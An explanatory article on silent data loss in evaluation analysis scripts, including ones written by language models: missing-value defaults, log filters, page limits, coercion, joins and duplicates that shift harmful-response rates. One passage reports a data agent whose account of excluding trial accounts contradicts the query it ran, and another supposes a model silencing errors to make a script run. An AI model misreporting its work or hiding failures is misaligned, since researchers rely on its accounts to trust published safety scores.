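# Silent data loss in analysis scripts written by language models

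## What is silent data loss, and why does it matter for an evaluation score?

An AI evaluation scores a language model on its responses to a fixed set of questions, requests or tasks. Safety researchers use these scores to compare models, for instance by how often each one goes along with a request for harmful help. After each response is judged, an analysis script, often a short one, loads the records, cleans them and computes an average. Silent data loss occurs when the script finishes without an error or warning but leaves some records out of the calculation, so the score looks complete but covers only part of the data.

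Researchers can now ask a language model for that script instead of writing it. People who write their own code also lose data silently, but a researcher who uses a model's script may never have decided to leave any data out, and may never have read the line that drops it.

### From planned runs to a reported rate

A run is one attempt by one model at one evaluation item. The experiment's configuration fixes the number of runs before anyone reads any data. Sending 1,000 requests once to each of two models makes 2,000 planned runs. Each run should produce one row in a results table.

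The guide to *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, describes an evaluation as a dataset of items, a solver that produces an answer to each item, and a scorer that evaluates the answer. The scorer acts as the grader, the program or language model that judges the evaluated model's output. A program can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. It is harder to tell by matching text whether a long reply contains real help with a crime, so the grader in that case may be a second language model, which writes its verdict as text. Inspect stores responses, verdicts and errors in log files.

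Logs are nested records, so an analyst has to convert them to a table before averaging the scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Dataframes* documents a function that turns a folder of logs into a table with one row per attempt and columns for the score and any error. The table is a pandas table, pandas being a Python library for handling tabular data. Other analysts work in R, a statistical programming language, or load the tables into a database and query them in SQL, the standard database language. All three have a marker for a missing value, or empty cell, which is NaN in pandas, NA in R and NULL in SQL. Inspect's reader routinely produces empty cells because many log fields are optional. When a record lacks a field, the reader leaves the cell empty unless the analyst has marked that field as required.

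The same documentation shows how to read only logs whose status is "success". One log holds many runs, so this one-line filter leaves out every run of an interrupted evaluation, including any that had finished.

The script then groups the rows by model, counts them and divides. In a test of responses to harmful requests, the result may be a harmful-response rate, the share of those requests that the model complied with, where lower is safer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 instead uses a harmless response rate, where higher is safer.

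Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a model's score as a nested function: S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))). Here D is the dataset, P the prompts, I the procedure that gets responses from model m, E the extraction and scoring of answers, and A the aggregation into a final score. Each stage works only on what the previous stage passed on, so the aggregation step cannot count a run that disappeared during extraction. They include the "denominator policy" among the settings that a benchmark should publish.

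### What a lost row does to a rate

A harmful-response rate is the number of runs in which the model complied (the numerator) divided by the number of runs the script counts (the denominator). If two of ten runs are harmful, the correct rate is 20%. Losing data from one run can produce three different wrong rates, none of which would look odd to a reader. If the script drops a harmful row, one harmful run remains among nine, and the rate falls to 11.1%. If it drops a harmless row, two harmful runs remain among nine, and the rate rises to 22.2%. If a harmful run's row stays in the table but loses its verdict, and the script counts the blank as "not harmful", only the numerator changes, and the rate falls to 10%.

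The effect can be much larger. In one cybersecurity task that Berriche and colleagues audited, Google's Gemma-4 produced 1,000 outputs, but the scoring code could read only two, both of which were correct. The benchmark divides correct answers by readable answers, which gives 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 outputs gives 0.2%, which would at least have made the problem visible. Neither figure measures the model's ability well, since the same model reached 70.9% once the auditors had standardized the prompts, the generation settings and the extraction of answers.

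The right denominator depends on why a run has no score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* separates wrong answers and answers that ignore the requested format from technical failures, such as API errors, and from cases where the grader returns no result. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) applies a similar distinction. A completed response with no usable answer scores zero and stays among the 294 items. If a server error or timeout persists through three retries, the item is left blank and the denominator drops by one. The paper reports both denominators. Scoring an unusable answer as zero makes sense for a test of ability, because a garbled answer is not a correct one. It works less well for a harmful-response rate, because a garbled answer is neither clearly compliance nor clearly refusal.

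If an analyst doesn't decide how to count runs without a score, the evaluation software's settings determine it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's function for the frequency of each verdict divides by the number of scored observations unless it is set to return counts, so a run without a score is left out of the denominator. The institute's *Handling Errors* describes an option that tends to do the opposite. It scores a run that ended in an error on whatever state the run had reached, and includes that run in the result.

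### Stated and silent exclusions

Leaving runs out is often reasonable. In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT‑4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. This score left out 23 tasks that would not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI listed them and noted that counting them as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. The research organisation Epoch AI drops 16 tasks from the same benchmark. On its page *SWE-bench Verified*, it explains why and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if a model solved every other task and none of the 16.

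Papers can also disclose small exclusions and show how they affect the results. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian clinical policy, leaves out 38 of 7,952 results and accounts for each one. Three of these are unparseable replies in its blind test. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6 points to 73.7%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a parse-error rate of 4.6% for Sonnet and computes its results three times, with parse errors excluded, counted as safe, and counted as harmful. It finds that changing the judge's set-up shifts a safety score by an average of 11.5 points when parse errors are excluded or counted as safe, and 13.7 points when they are counted as harmful.

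In all these cases a reader can redo the sum. A silent exclusion makes the same subtraction, but the report doesn't give the count or the reason, so a reader can't check it. An exclusion may be a bad idea even when the report states it, and a silent one may turn out to be harmless.

Silent data loss can change an evaluation's conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models that answer directly with the same models inside ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and action. Gemini's measured safety was 1.6 percentage points lower with ReAct than with direct answering when the analysis counted parse failures as unsafe, but 0.6 points higher when it ignored them. Both differences are small, but a reader who saw only the second would conclude that ReAct was slightly safer for this model.

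### Errors that do not stop the script

Silent data loss is one kind of silent error, which is a wrong result from code that finishes without a warning or an exception (an error message that halts the program). By contrast, if a script tries to read a column that does not exist, Python raises an exception and no score appears, so nobody publishes a wrong one.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from data-analysis agents, which are language models that write and run code over several steps. One agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side and merged them without telling the software how to pair the entries. The software matched every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. Another agent lost a whole year of data when it joined two tables, and the analysis carried on. Such cases were common in the paper's audit,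 where 405 of the 580 runs that scored zero delivered normal-looking but wrong results. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines silent failure to include incorrect output and, more relevant here, incomplete output.

A single setting can determine whether a failure is loud or silent. By default, Inspect's log reader aborts with an error when a required field is missing. With the option `strict=False`, it continues and returns the table along with a list of the errors. If a script uses the table but never prints the list, its user won't see the errors.

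### Who chose to leave the rows out?

Suppose a researcher types, "Compute the harmful-response rate for each model." The request doesn't specify whether a run counts when the grader timed out, but the code has to either include that run in the denominator or leave it out. Yan and colleagues observe that turning a question into code requires deciding on the data source, the scope, the meaning of the fields and the statistical definition. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, make the same point about averages, which require the computation to define both a numerator and a denominator even if the user mentioned neither.

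A researcher who writes the script makes these decisions herself. She may make them carelessly, but she has at least handled the data and may remember that one model's log was full of blanks. When a language model writes the script, she receives the decisions together with a finished result. This is now an ordinary way to work. The Inspect guide, for example, points users of coding agents to a plugin that teaches the agent to read logs and analyse results.

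She should read the code, but the line that drops the rows may look like routine tidying, and if a default causes the loss, there may be no such line. She also can't safely rely on the model's own account of its work. Dutta and Moharir describe a case in which an agent claims to have left trial accounts out of an analysis, but the query it ran includes them. They also note that the people who use the answer often cannot reconstruct the query. Most readers of a safety report are in the same position, since they see only a percentage and perhaps a chart.

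### An invented evaluation of two models

Suppose models A and B each receive the same 1,000 harmful requests once, so each model has 1,000 planned runs. A grader marks each response as harmful or not. A language model then writes a script to compute the harmful-response rates from the logs, and the script finishes without a warning.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planned runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
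| Runs in the denominator | 980 | 850 |
| Harmful responses among them | 78 | 51 |
| Reported harmful-response rate | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The published report includes only the last row, where B looks safer. The division is correct in both cases, but it leaves out 20 of A's runs and 150 of B's, and a reader can't tell this from the percentages. B's lead is also small compared with the number of missing runs. With 17 more harmful responses among its 850 counted runs, B would have matched A's 8.0%, so either model could have the lower true rate.

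There are four ways in which a script like this one commonly loses runs:

- **Missing values:** a run with an empty cell drops out when the script deletes incomplete rows or skips blanks while averaging.
- **Default filters:** a function leaves out some category of record unless the analyst tells it otherwise, and nothing in the script mentions the exclusion.
- **Joins:** when the script matches two tables, say verdicts against requests, a run whose identifier has no partner in the other table can disappear.
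- **Unparseable outputs:** the model or the grader did produce text, but the script cannot extract from it the answer or verdict it expects, and the run ends up without a score.

A's 20 runs and B's 150 could have gone by any of these routes, or by several in turn.

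## How do missing values and default settings remove rows without an error?

A script can lose rows while every function in it works correctly. Deleting incomplete rows, skipping blanks in an average and fetching results one page at a time are useful operations, so the software does them without raising an error, even if the user only left a default setting alone. The loss biases the result if the missing rows would have scored differently from the rows that stay, but otherwise does little harm. The reason a row went missing often helps indicate whether its score would have differed. A script can lose runs at every step, from collecting the logs to computing the rate.

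### Reading only the successful logs

In the invented evaluation of models A and B, suppose the researcher launched every request as a separate evaluation, so that each of the 2,000 logs holds one run. The script begins with the "success" filter from the UK AI Security Institute's documentation:

```python
logs = list_eval_logs("logs", filter=lambda log: log.status == "success")
runs = samples_df(logs)
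# model A: 1,000 -> 995 runs     model B: 1,000 -> 960 runs
```

Five of A's runs and 40 of B's crashed. Their logs have the status "error", so the script never loads them. These runs have no rows in the table, so a later search for missing values will not find them.

According to *inspect_ai.log*, UK AISI's reference page for these functions, the filter receives only each log's header, without the individual runs, so it works on whole logs. If B's 1,000 runs had shared one log, a crash near the end would have removed all of them. The researcher would have noticed that B was missing from the results, but she is less likely to notice 40 missing runs.

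If someone has successfully rerun all the crashed evaluations, the filter only prevents double counting. Inspect can list the logs that still need a retry, which are those with the status "error" or "cancelled" and no corresponding successful log. If any remain, it matters why the runs crashed. A network outage may affect all requests equally. A timeout probably doesn't, since a model that complies with a harmful request usually writes more than one that refuses, and in agent tasks it also takes more steps. Cancelled logs are also a concern because a person decided when to stop, perhaps after seeing some of the results.

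The status "success" also doesn't guarantee that every run in a log finished. Inspect can rebuild a log after a crash, and UK AISI documents a setting that marks any runs the crash interrupted as terminated. Terminated runs count as final, and the rebuilt log gets the status "success" once every expected run is final. Another function, which reads runs from a log one at a time, raises an error by default if any are missing from the file. Setting `all_samples_required=False` turns off that error, so the script continues with only the runs in the file.

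### Page limits, sampled histories and cut-offs

Many teams send their results to an experiment tracker, a database with a web interface for storing and comparing experiments. A tracker may hold too many records to return at once, so a script receives them in pages. With MLflow, an open-source tracker, a request might look like this:

```python
page = client.search_runs(["42"], max_results=1000)
# 1,400 stored results -> 1,000
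```

The response includes a token for requesting the next page, and the script has to keep requesting pages until there are no more tokens. If it requests only one page, it gets every result from an experiment with 300 results but loses data once the experiment grows past 1,000. The order of the results determines which ones go missing. If there are 1,400 results and the newest come first, the script loses the 400 oldest. Most of those may belong to a single model if the team tested its models one after another.

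Weights & Biases, a commercial tracker, has one method that returns a sample of an experiment's history and another that returns all of it:

```python
h = run.history(samples=500)     # 20,000 logged steps -> 500 rows
h = list(run.scan_history())     # 20,000 logged steps -> 20,000 rows
```

A sample is fine for drawing a curve but unreliable for rare events, which safety evaluations often need to count. Suppose an agent took a forbidden action in 12 of the 20,000 steps. A random sample of 500 steps would miss all 12 about three times in four, and the script would then report zero forbidden actions.

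Scripts also contain cut-offs that someone added for a quick test and forgot to remove. The option `nrows=1000` tells pandas to read only the first 1,000 rows of a file, and the slice `records[:1000]` has the same effect on a Python list. Losing the remaining rows makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them if the file was shuffled. If the file was sorted by topic, the cut-off can remove every request about a topic such as weapons.

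Python's `zip` function, which pairs up the items of two lists, has a less obvious cut-off. It stops at the end of the shorter list:

```python
pairs = list(zip(requests, verdicts))
# 500 requests, 480 verdicts -> 480 pairs
```

Mismatched pairs may be a bigger problem than the 20 lost requests. If the first missing verdict belonged to the third request, that request now has the fourth request's verdict, and nearly every later pair is wrong too. With `strict=True`, Python raises an error when the lengths differ.

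Sometimes the script cuts the text but keeps the row. Inspect builds its default table from summaries of the runs. According to the UK AI Security Institute, these summaries hold reduced versions of five fields, including the input and the metadata. Using them saves time and does no harm if the script needs only the scores. But a script that selects requests containing a certain phrase will miss any request in which the phrase comes after the cut. Setting `full=True` loads the complete text.

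### Replies that turn into missing values

Analysts often save a table as a CSV file, a text file with commas between the cells, and load it again in another script. Loading it can turn a genuine reply into a missing value, because pandas by default treats about twenty strings in a CSV file as missing, including "N/A", "n/a", "NA", "NULL", "None" and "nan".

```python
pd.DataFrame({"reply": ["N/A", "None", "none", "I can't help"]}).to_csv("r.csv")
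pd.read_csv("r.csv")["reply"].notna().sum()
# 4 replies -> 2
```

A cell is read as missing only if its entire contents exactly match a missing-value string. "None" is lost, but "none" and "N/A." with a full stop are kept. Two models that give equivalent replies can therefore lose different numbers of them because of capitalization or punctuation.

Setting `keep_default_na=False` turns off pandas' built-in list of text values to read as missing. Declaring the column as text doesn't help because, according to the pandas documentation, setting a data type doesn't change how missing values are treated. The same default affects software built on pandas. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to make load_dataset interpret "N/A" as a string*, a user found that the company's dataset loader had turned the text "N/A" into a missing value. The reply explained that the loader reads CSV files with pandas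 and recommended the same option.

Converting text such as "N/A" to a missing value makes sense for a column of measurements, where it means that nobody took one, but much less sense for a column of model replies. If a test asks which of four steps in a procedure is dangerous, "None" may be the correct answer. If a request is harmful, a bare "N/A" is a harmless reply, so deleting its row raises the measured rate of harmful responses.

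### Deleting incomplete rows

Missing values usually lead to lost rows through `dropna()`, which, when called with no arguments, deletes every row that has a missing value in any column. The example in the pandas documentation is a table of three people with columns for name, toy and date of birth. Only one person has all three values, so only one row remains.

In the invented evaluation, the script loads the replies from a file with three columns, for the model, the request's identifier and the reply:

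```python
replies = pd.read_csv("replies.csv").dropna()
# model A: 995 -> 990 runs       model B: 960 -> 930 runs
```

Five of A's replies and 30 of B's were either empty or read "N/A". All 35 runs had finished normally, and the grader could have judged them. An "N/A" is fairly clearly harmless. An empty reply is harder to interpret because it could be a refusal, or a safety filter at the model's provider may have removed a harmful answer. The script has now lost 10 of A's runs and 70 of B's before reading any verdicts.

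The damage can be much greater when the table has columns that the calculation doesn't use. Suppose a table has 500 rows, each with a verdict, and a comment column that the grader fills in only when it is unsure:

```python
clean = df.dropna()                      # 500 -> 60 rows
clean = df.dropna(subset=["verdict"])    # 500 -> 500 rows
```

If 40 of the 500 responses are harmful, including 18 of the 60 with a comment, the correct rate is 8%, but the first line gives 30%. All 440 rows it deletes have valid verdicts. If the script uses the `subset` argument to check only the columns that matter, it deletes only the rows that an average of the verdicts would have skipped anyway.

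Calling `dropna()` with no arguments can delete valid rows from Inspect's tables. Among the default columns that the UK AI Security Institute lists, the description is empty when an item has none, and the token-limit column is empty when the evaluation set no limit. For many evaluations, `dropna()` would therefore delete every row, which is easy to notice. The error column can cause a less obvious loss. By default, it holds an empty string when a run had no error, and pandas doesn't count an empty string as missing. But if the table is saved to a CSV file and read back, pandas treats those empty strings as missing values, and `dropna()` would then delete the runs that had no error.

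### Values that fail to convert and records that fail to load

Graders sometimes give a score instead of a verdict, for instance a harm rating from 1 to 10. The column arrives as text, and the script has to convert it to numbers. By default `pd.to_numeric` raises an error at the first value it can't convert. The option `errors="coerce"` replaces each such value with a missing value instead:

```python
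scores = pd.to_numeric(df["rating"], errors="coerce")
scores.mean()
# 500 ratings -> 465 numbers in the average
```

The coercion is safe if the 35 other cells contain only dashes or blanks. But suppose the grader writes a plain "2" for a mild response and "9 (severe)" for a bad one. If the 465 plain ratings average 2.0 and the other 35 average 9.0, the coercion removes the worst responses in the set, and the script reports a mean of 2.0 when the correct mean is about 2.5.

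A `try`/`except` block does something similar to whole records. It tells Python what to do if a piece of code raises an exception, and the shortest instruction is to move on:

```python
for record in records:
    try:
        rows.append({"id": record["id"], "reply": record["reply"].strip()})
    except Exception:
        continue
# 500 records -> 300 rows
```

This loop trims the spaces around each reply. Some model providers can return a refusal in a separate field and leave the normal reply field empty. Trimming an empty field raises an exception, and the loop skips the record. If 200 of the 500 records are such refusals and 24 of the rest are harmful, the measured rate of harmful replies rises from 4.8% to 8.0%. A model that refuses more often has more refusals dropped, so the error partly hides the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

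Skipping a record can be reasonable when the loop catches only one expected exception, such as the one caused by a blank last line in a file. `except Exception` catches nearly every error, including those caused by typos in the script. If a field name is misspelled in code that runs only for some records, the loop will skip exactly those records.

Reading a CSV file offers the same choice in a single argument. For pandas, a bad line is one with too many fields, and the default is to stop with an error. With `on_bad_lines="warn"` it skips the line and prints a warning, and with `on_bad_lines="skip"` it skips the line silently:

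```python
df = pd.read_csv("runs.csv", on_bad_lines="skip")
# 500 lines -> 455 rows
```

Bad lines appear when the program that wrote the file put no quotation marks around the replies, because every comma in a reply then looks like the start of a new cell. Long replies have more commas than short ones. "I can't help with that." has none, while a page of working instructions has dozens, so the skipped lines will contain a disproportionate share of the harmful responses. Setting this one argument to "skip" makes the error go away, so a person in a hurry, or a language model asked to get the script running, may choose it.

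### Averages, groups and filters

A row that remains after cleaning can still drop out of the final calculation. Suppose a column contains 1 for a harmful response, 0 for a harmless one and a blank where there is no verdict. Of its 500 cells, 46 are 1, 414 are 0 and 40 are blank.

```python
df["harmful"].mean()             # 46 / 460 = 10.0%
df["harmful"].sum() / len(df)    # 46 / 500 = 9.2%
```

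The mean skips blanks unless the script sets `skipna=False`, and then a single blank makes the whole result blank. The pandas guide *Working with missing data* explains that a sum treats blanks as zero. Dividing that sum by the number of rows therefore counts all 40 blank runs as harmless. `(df["verdict"] == "harmful").mean()` also gives 9.2%, because comparing a blank with "harmful" returns false under the default text type. All three expressions seem like natural ways to compute a harmful-response rate, but only the first leaves out the 40 runs.

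Grouping is another place where blanks vanish. A script that reports results by topic will probably use `groupby`:

```python
df.groupby("topic")["harmful"].mean()
# 500 rows in the table, 430 rows in the groups
```

By default, pandas drops rows with a missing group key, so 70 requests with no topic label would not appear in a table grouped by topic. Setting `dropna=False` keeps them as a separate group. Their absence may not matter if someone mislaid a few labels, but if the unlabelled requests are the newest ones, such as a batch of attack prompts that nobody has classified yet, the table omits the hardest part of the test. In a sales example from PBPython's *Pandas Groupby Warning*, the rows without a customer segment account for 981,000 out of 8 million in sales, about 12%.

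The function `value_counts`, which counts how often each value occurs, also ignores missing values by default. With `normalize=True` it returns shares, which add up to 100% even though some rows are left out. In an example from the pandas documentation, the number 3 occurs twice in a list of six entries, one of them missing. Its share is 0.4 because the function divides by five.

Users have complained about the grouping default for years. In *ENH*, a feature request to the pandas developers, tehunter (2025) asked for a warning whenever `groupby` drops missing keys and the user hasn't explicitly chosen that behaviour. tehunter argued that even experienced users forget the setting or don't know that their data contain blanks. A maintainer replied that he would rather change the default so that `groupby` keeps the blank group, and that he planned to start on this after version 3.0. That version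 came out in January 2026, and the 3.x documentation still gives `dropna=True` as the default. The drawback of changing it is that existing scripts would start returning an extra group.

Version 3.0 of pandas did change a related default. When a script groups by a categorical column, which has a fixed list of permitted values, the results now include only the groups that have at least one row. This keeps tables short when the list is long, but if an earlier step has removed every run on one topic, that topic is now missing from the results instead of appearing with a blank score as before.

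Filter conditions can contain blanks too. Suppose a column records whether a reviewer approved each run, and the reviewer hasn't reached some of them. pandas' *What’s new in 3.1.0 (October 22, 2026)* (2026) describes a new filter that treats a blank in the condition as false by default, so it removes the unreviewed runs along with the rejected ones. Setting `na="raise"` stops the script instead. Dropping unreviewed runs is sensible if the reviewer reviews them in random order, but not if she starts with those that look suspicious.

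### The same steps in R and SQL

SQL has a stricter notion of a missing value. NULL means "unknown", so a comparison with NULL is neither true nor false but also unknown, and a `WHERE` clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose a team marks its trial runs as "pilot" and wants to exclude them:

```sql
SELECT AVG(harmful) FROM runs WHERE tag <> 'pilot';
-- 500 rows -> 150 rows
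SELECT AVG(harmful) FROM runs WHERE tag IS DISTINCT FROM 'pilot';
-- 500 rows -> 450 rows
```

Here 50 runs have the tag "pilot", 150 have the tag "main" and 300 have no tag. The researcher meant to exclude 50 runs, but the first query excludes 350. If the team started using the "main" tag only after switching to a newer model, the query removes most of the older model's runs. A query with `NOT IN` returns no rows at all if the list of values to exclude contains even one NULL. When every row has a tag, all these versions give the same result, so testing the query on a small, complete table won't reveal the difference.

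The nearest pandas equivalent, `df[df["tag"] != "pilot"]`, keeps the 300 untagged rows if the column has the default text type. R behaves differently again, and its add-on packages, such as the popular table package dplyr, don't always follow the base language.

| Operation on a column with missing values | pandas | R | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the column | Skips them | Returns NA unless the script sets `na.rm=TRUE` | Skips them |
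| Count the rows in each group | `value_counts` omits them | `table()` omits them, dplyr's `count()` keeps them | `GROUP BY` with `COUNT(*)` keeps them |
| Keep rows that differ from a given value | Keeps them | dplyr's `filter()` drops them | Drops them |

A researcher who asks a language model to translate a working script into another language can get a different denominator from a line that looks the same. Standard SQL puts rows with a NULL key together in one group, and tehunter likewise cites SQL as a language that keeps them. Third Bit's *Coding*, a guide to working with code from language models, nevertheless lists a `GROUP BY` that drops these rows as a common silent error in generated SQL, and warns that some databases discard them. When rows go missing from a grouped SQL query, the `WHERE` clause is usually a better place to look than the `GROUP BY`.

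R and pandas also read files differently. R's basic `read.csv` treats "NA" as missing by default but not "N/A", so R would have kept the replies from the invented evaluation that were lost in pandas, except for empty ones outside text columns.

R's average is the one entry in the table that makes the problem visible, because a single missing value turns the whole result into NA. The usual response is to add `na.rm=TRUE`, which removes the missing values and the signal together. R's statistical models give much less warning. The standard functions for regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several variables at once, leave out any row with a missing value in a variable that the model uses:

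```r
m1 <- glm(harmful ~ model, family = binomial, data = runs)
m2 <- glm(harmful ~ model + response_time, family = binomial, data = runs)
c(nobs(m1), nobs(m2))
# 500 and 430 rows
```

Both lines estimate the difference between models, but the second also adjusts for response time and uses 70 fewer runs, possibly those in which a timeout prevented the software from recording a response time. If the difference shrinks in the second analysis, the researcher may conclude that response time explained part of it, when the loss of those runs could be the cause. R's full summary reports the deleted observations near the end, but a script that extracts only the estimates, as most scripts that build a results table do, never prints that line. Setting `na.action = na.fail` makes the function stop with an error if a value is missing.

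## How does joining two tables lose runs?

A row with no missing values can still disappear when a script combines two tables. Evaluation results are often spread across several files. One may hold the models' replies, another the grader's verdicts, a third the topic of each request, and a fourth the models' full names and release dates. Software that grades each reply immediately can store the verdict next to it, but if a team later regrades old replies with a better grader, the new verdicts usually go in a separate file.

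The script puts the pieces back together with a join, which matches the rows of two tables by a key. The key is the column or columns that identify a row in both tables, such as model and item number. Joins normally compare keys exactly, so the texts "0412" and "412" don't match even when they refer to the same item. The type of join determines what happens to a row without a match.

### What each type of join keeps

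Suppose one file has the replies to requests 1 to 5, and another has verdicts on requests 3 to 6. The grader never reached requests 1 and 2, and an earlier step deleted the reply to request 6. The verdicts on requests 3 and 6 are "harmful", and those on 4 and 5 are "harmless". An inner join keeps only requests 3 to 5, which occur in both files. A left join keeps all five replies and leaves the verdict blank for requests 1 and 2.

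*Beyond Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2026) gives an example of a join in which no rows match. One table has a value for the country "US" in 2000, 2001 and 2002, and the other has a second value for "USA" in the same years. An analyst who joins them by country and year wants three rows with both values. In R, the inner join instead returns an empty table, and none of the four types of join produces an error or a warning.

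| Type of join | Rows it returns | Rows, replies and verdicts | Verdicts in the average | Rows, Peng's tables |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inner | Those with a key in both tables | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Left | All of the first table | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | All of the second table | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Full | All of both tables | 6 | 4 | 6 |

A left join keeps the two ungraded replies in the table, where the researcher can find them, but it doesn't put the lost runs back into the score. If the script averages the verdicts and skips blanks, the inner and left joins both give a harmful-response rate of one in three, while the right and full joins give two in four.

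Peng proposes writing the expected result into the script as a class, a formal definition of a type of object. In R, a class can include a validity method, a function that checks whether an object fits the definition. His method for the merged table checks the number of rows and columns, the column names and whether any values are missing. When the script tries to turn the joined table into an object of this class, R returns an error. Checking only the number of rows would miss the problem, because the left join returns the expected three rows but leaves the second value blank in all of them. The analyst also has to know what the right result looks like. That may be hard in exploratory work, but an evaluation has a known number of planned runs.

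pandas performs an inner join unless the script asks for another type, so `replies.merge(verdicts, on="item")` discards unmatched rows without containing the word "inner". According to pandas' *Merge, join, concatenate and compare*, the similar function `DataFrame.join` performs a left join by default. In SQL, a plain `JOIN` is an inner join. dplyr has a separate function for each type, and the dplyr documentation advises against inner joins in most analyses because observations get lost too easily.

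An inner join works well when the second table is a list of rows to keep, such as the 400 requests that passed a quality review. It is a poor choice for attaching verdicts, because the researcher needs to know if a reply has none. In Yan and colleagues' audit, the agent that lost a whole year of data had used an inner join.

### Why keys fail to match

In the invented evaluation, the script attaches the verdicts to the replies that survived the earlier steps:

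```python
verdicts = pd.read_csv("verdicts.csv")
runs = replies.merge(verdicts, on=["model", "item"])
# model A: 990 -> 990 runs       model B: 930 -> 905 runs
```

B's evaluation had stopped partway and restarted. Before the restart, the software saved item numbers as "item-0412", and afterwards it saved them as "item-412". The verdicts file uses the first form throughout, so 25 of B's replies match no verdict and the join drops them. A's evaluation ran without a restart, so the join drops none of its runs. The script has now lost 10 of A's runs and 95 of B's.

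Losing these 25 runs may be fairly harmless, because the format of an item number is unrelated to the model's reply. But the runs were probably consecutive, so if the dataset groups its requests by topic, they may all concern the same topic.

Some mismatches do stop the script. As bobbyhadz's *You are trying to merge on int64 and object columns [Fixed]* shows, pandas raises an error when the key is a column of integers in one table and a column of text in the other. This often happens with zero-padded numbers, because pandas by default reads "007" in a numeric CSV column as the number 7, while a log in another format may keep it as text. The obvious fix is to convert the numbers to text, which can turn the error into a silent loss:

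```python
# items has the numbers 1 to 500, verdicts has "001" to "500"
items["item"] = items["item"].astype(str)
items.merge(verdicts, on="item")
# 500 requests -> 401
```

The number 7 becomes "7" rather than "007", so the first 99 requests disappear and only requests 100 to 500 match. If the number column contains a single blank, pandas by default stores the whole column as decimals, so 7 becomes "7.0" and nothing matches. The type error also doesn't appear if one column mixes integers and text, which may happen when a program changes its format halfway through a log.

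Dates can fail to match in the same way. *DataSage* (Liu, Song et al., 2025) describes how AgentPoirot, a data-analysis agent, tried to evaluate the effect of a summer marketing campaign on sales. The sales table stored dates as text, such as "2023-07-01", and the marketing table stored them as date objects, so the join returned an empty table. This led to the misleading conclusion that the campaign had no impact. A safety team could make the same mistake by joining an agent's actions to a monitor's alerts by date and concluding that the agent never set off an alert. Liu and colleagues use the case to motivate their own system, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

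Model names often differ between files too. Many providers offer an alias that points to the current version of a model, so one file may have "model-b" where another has "model-b-2026-08-01". An inner join on the name then removes every run of that model. The missing model would be obvious in a comparison of two models but less so on a leaderboard of forty. A stray space is harder to spot, because "weapons " and "weapons" look the same on screen. If the file of topic descriptions has the extra space, an inner join on topic removes every request about weapons.

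Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, studied six companies building data agents and found that mismatched identifiers were a recurring difficulty. The same book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. They built this problem into a benchmark, where 73% of the 104 questions require the agent to reconcile such identifiers. Because that figure reflects the benchmark's design, it doesn't estimate how common the problem is elsewhere.

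In one of their datasets, Ma and colleagues swapped similar-looking characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter O, independently in two tables, with roughly a 10% chance of a swap per character. If swaps could affect every character of a ten-character identifier, about 14% of identifiers would still match, so an exact join would return a small table that looked normal. Without a hint about the corrupted keys, the agents never discovered them and gave wrong answers. They also investigated less than they did with the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 39.4 tool calls per attempt instead of 53.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22.7 instead of 48.9.

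Warnings about keys can also cause errors. On a question from another dataset, an agent first reached the correct answer, then saw a hint about corrupted keys that applied only to other questions, and replaced its answer with a wrong one. Cleaning keys too aggressively can create false matches. If a test numbers its items from 1.1 to 1.10, converting the item numbers to decimals makes the first and last identical.

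### Missing keys and unintended keys

A row may also have no key, for instance because a program crashed before it wrote the item number. In SQL, an ordinary join never matches NULL with NULL, so an inner join drops these rows. pandas matches missing keys with each other, and its documentation warns that this can lead to unexpected results. dplyr also matches them unless the script sets `na_matches = "never"`.

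Suppose a file of 500 replies and a file of 500 verdicts each have ten rows with no item number, and all the other rows match. An inner join in SQL returns 490 rows. The same join in pandas returns 590, because each of the ten unnumbered replies pairs with each of the ten unnumbered verdicts. At most ten of those 100 pairs can be correct. Both results are wrong, but the SQL table is easier to mistake for a complete one.

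The key can also include columns that the analyst never meant to use. If a script doesn't specify a key, pandas joins on every column name that the two tables share:

```python
replies.merge(verdicts)          # joins on model, item and status
# 500 replies -> 470 rows
```

Here both files have a column called "status". It is "success" in every row of the replies file, but in the verdicts file it is "retried" for 30 runs that the grader had to judge again. Those runs have a reply and a valid verdict, but the join drops them because the two statuses differ. The script might have worked for months before someone added the status column to the verdicts file.

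### How duplicates hide the loss

An inner join drops rows whose key has no match in the other table and returns one row for every match, so a row with two matches appears twice. An example in the pandas guide shows both problems with two tables of four rows each. Two rows of the first table have no match and one has two matches, so the inner join returns 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 rows. The right join returns four rows, the same number as each input, even though half of the first table's rows are missing from it.

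In evaluations, duplicates often come from retries. Suppose a model gave 500 replies, 40 of them harmful. The join drops 20 replies because their keys don't match any verdict. The grader judged 20 other replies twice and saved the same verdict both times, so the joined table has 480 + 20 = 500 rows, as the researcher expects. If 10 of the lost replies and 2 of the duplicated ones were harmful, the table has 40 − 10 + 2 = 32 harmful rows, and the harmful-response rate falls from 8.0% to 6.4%.

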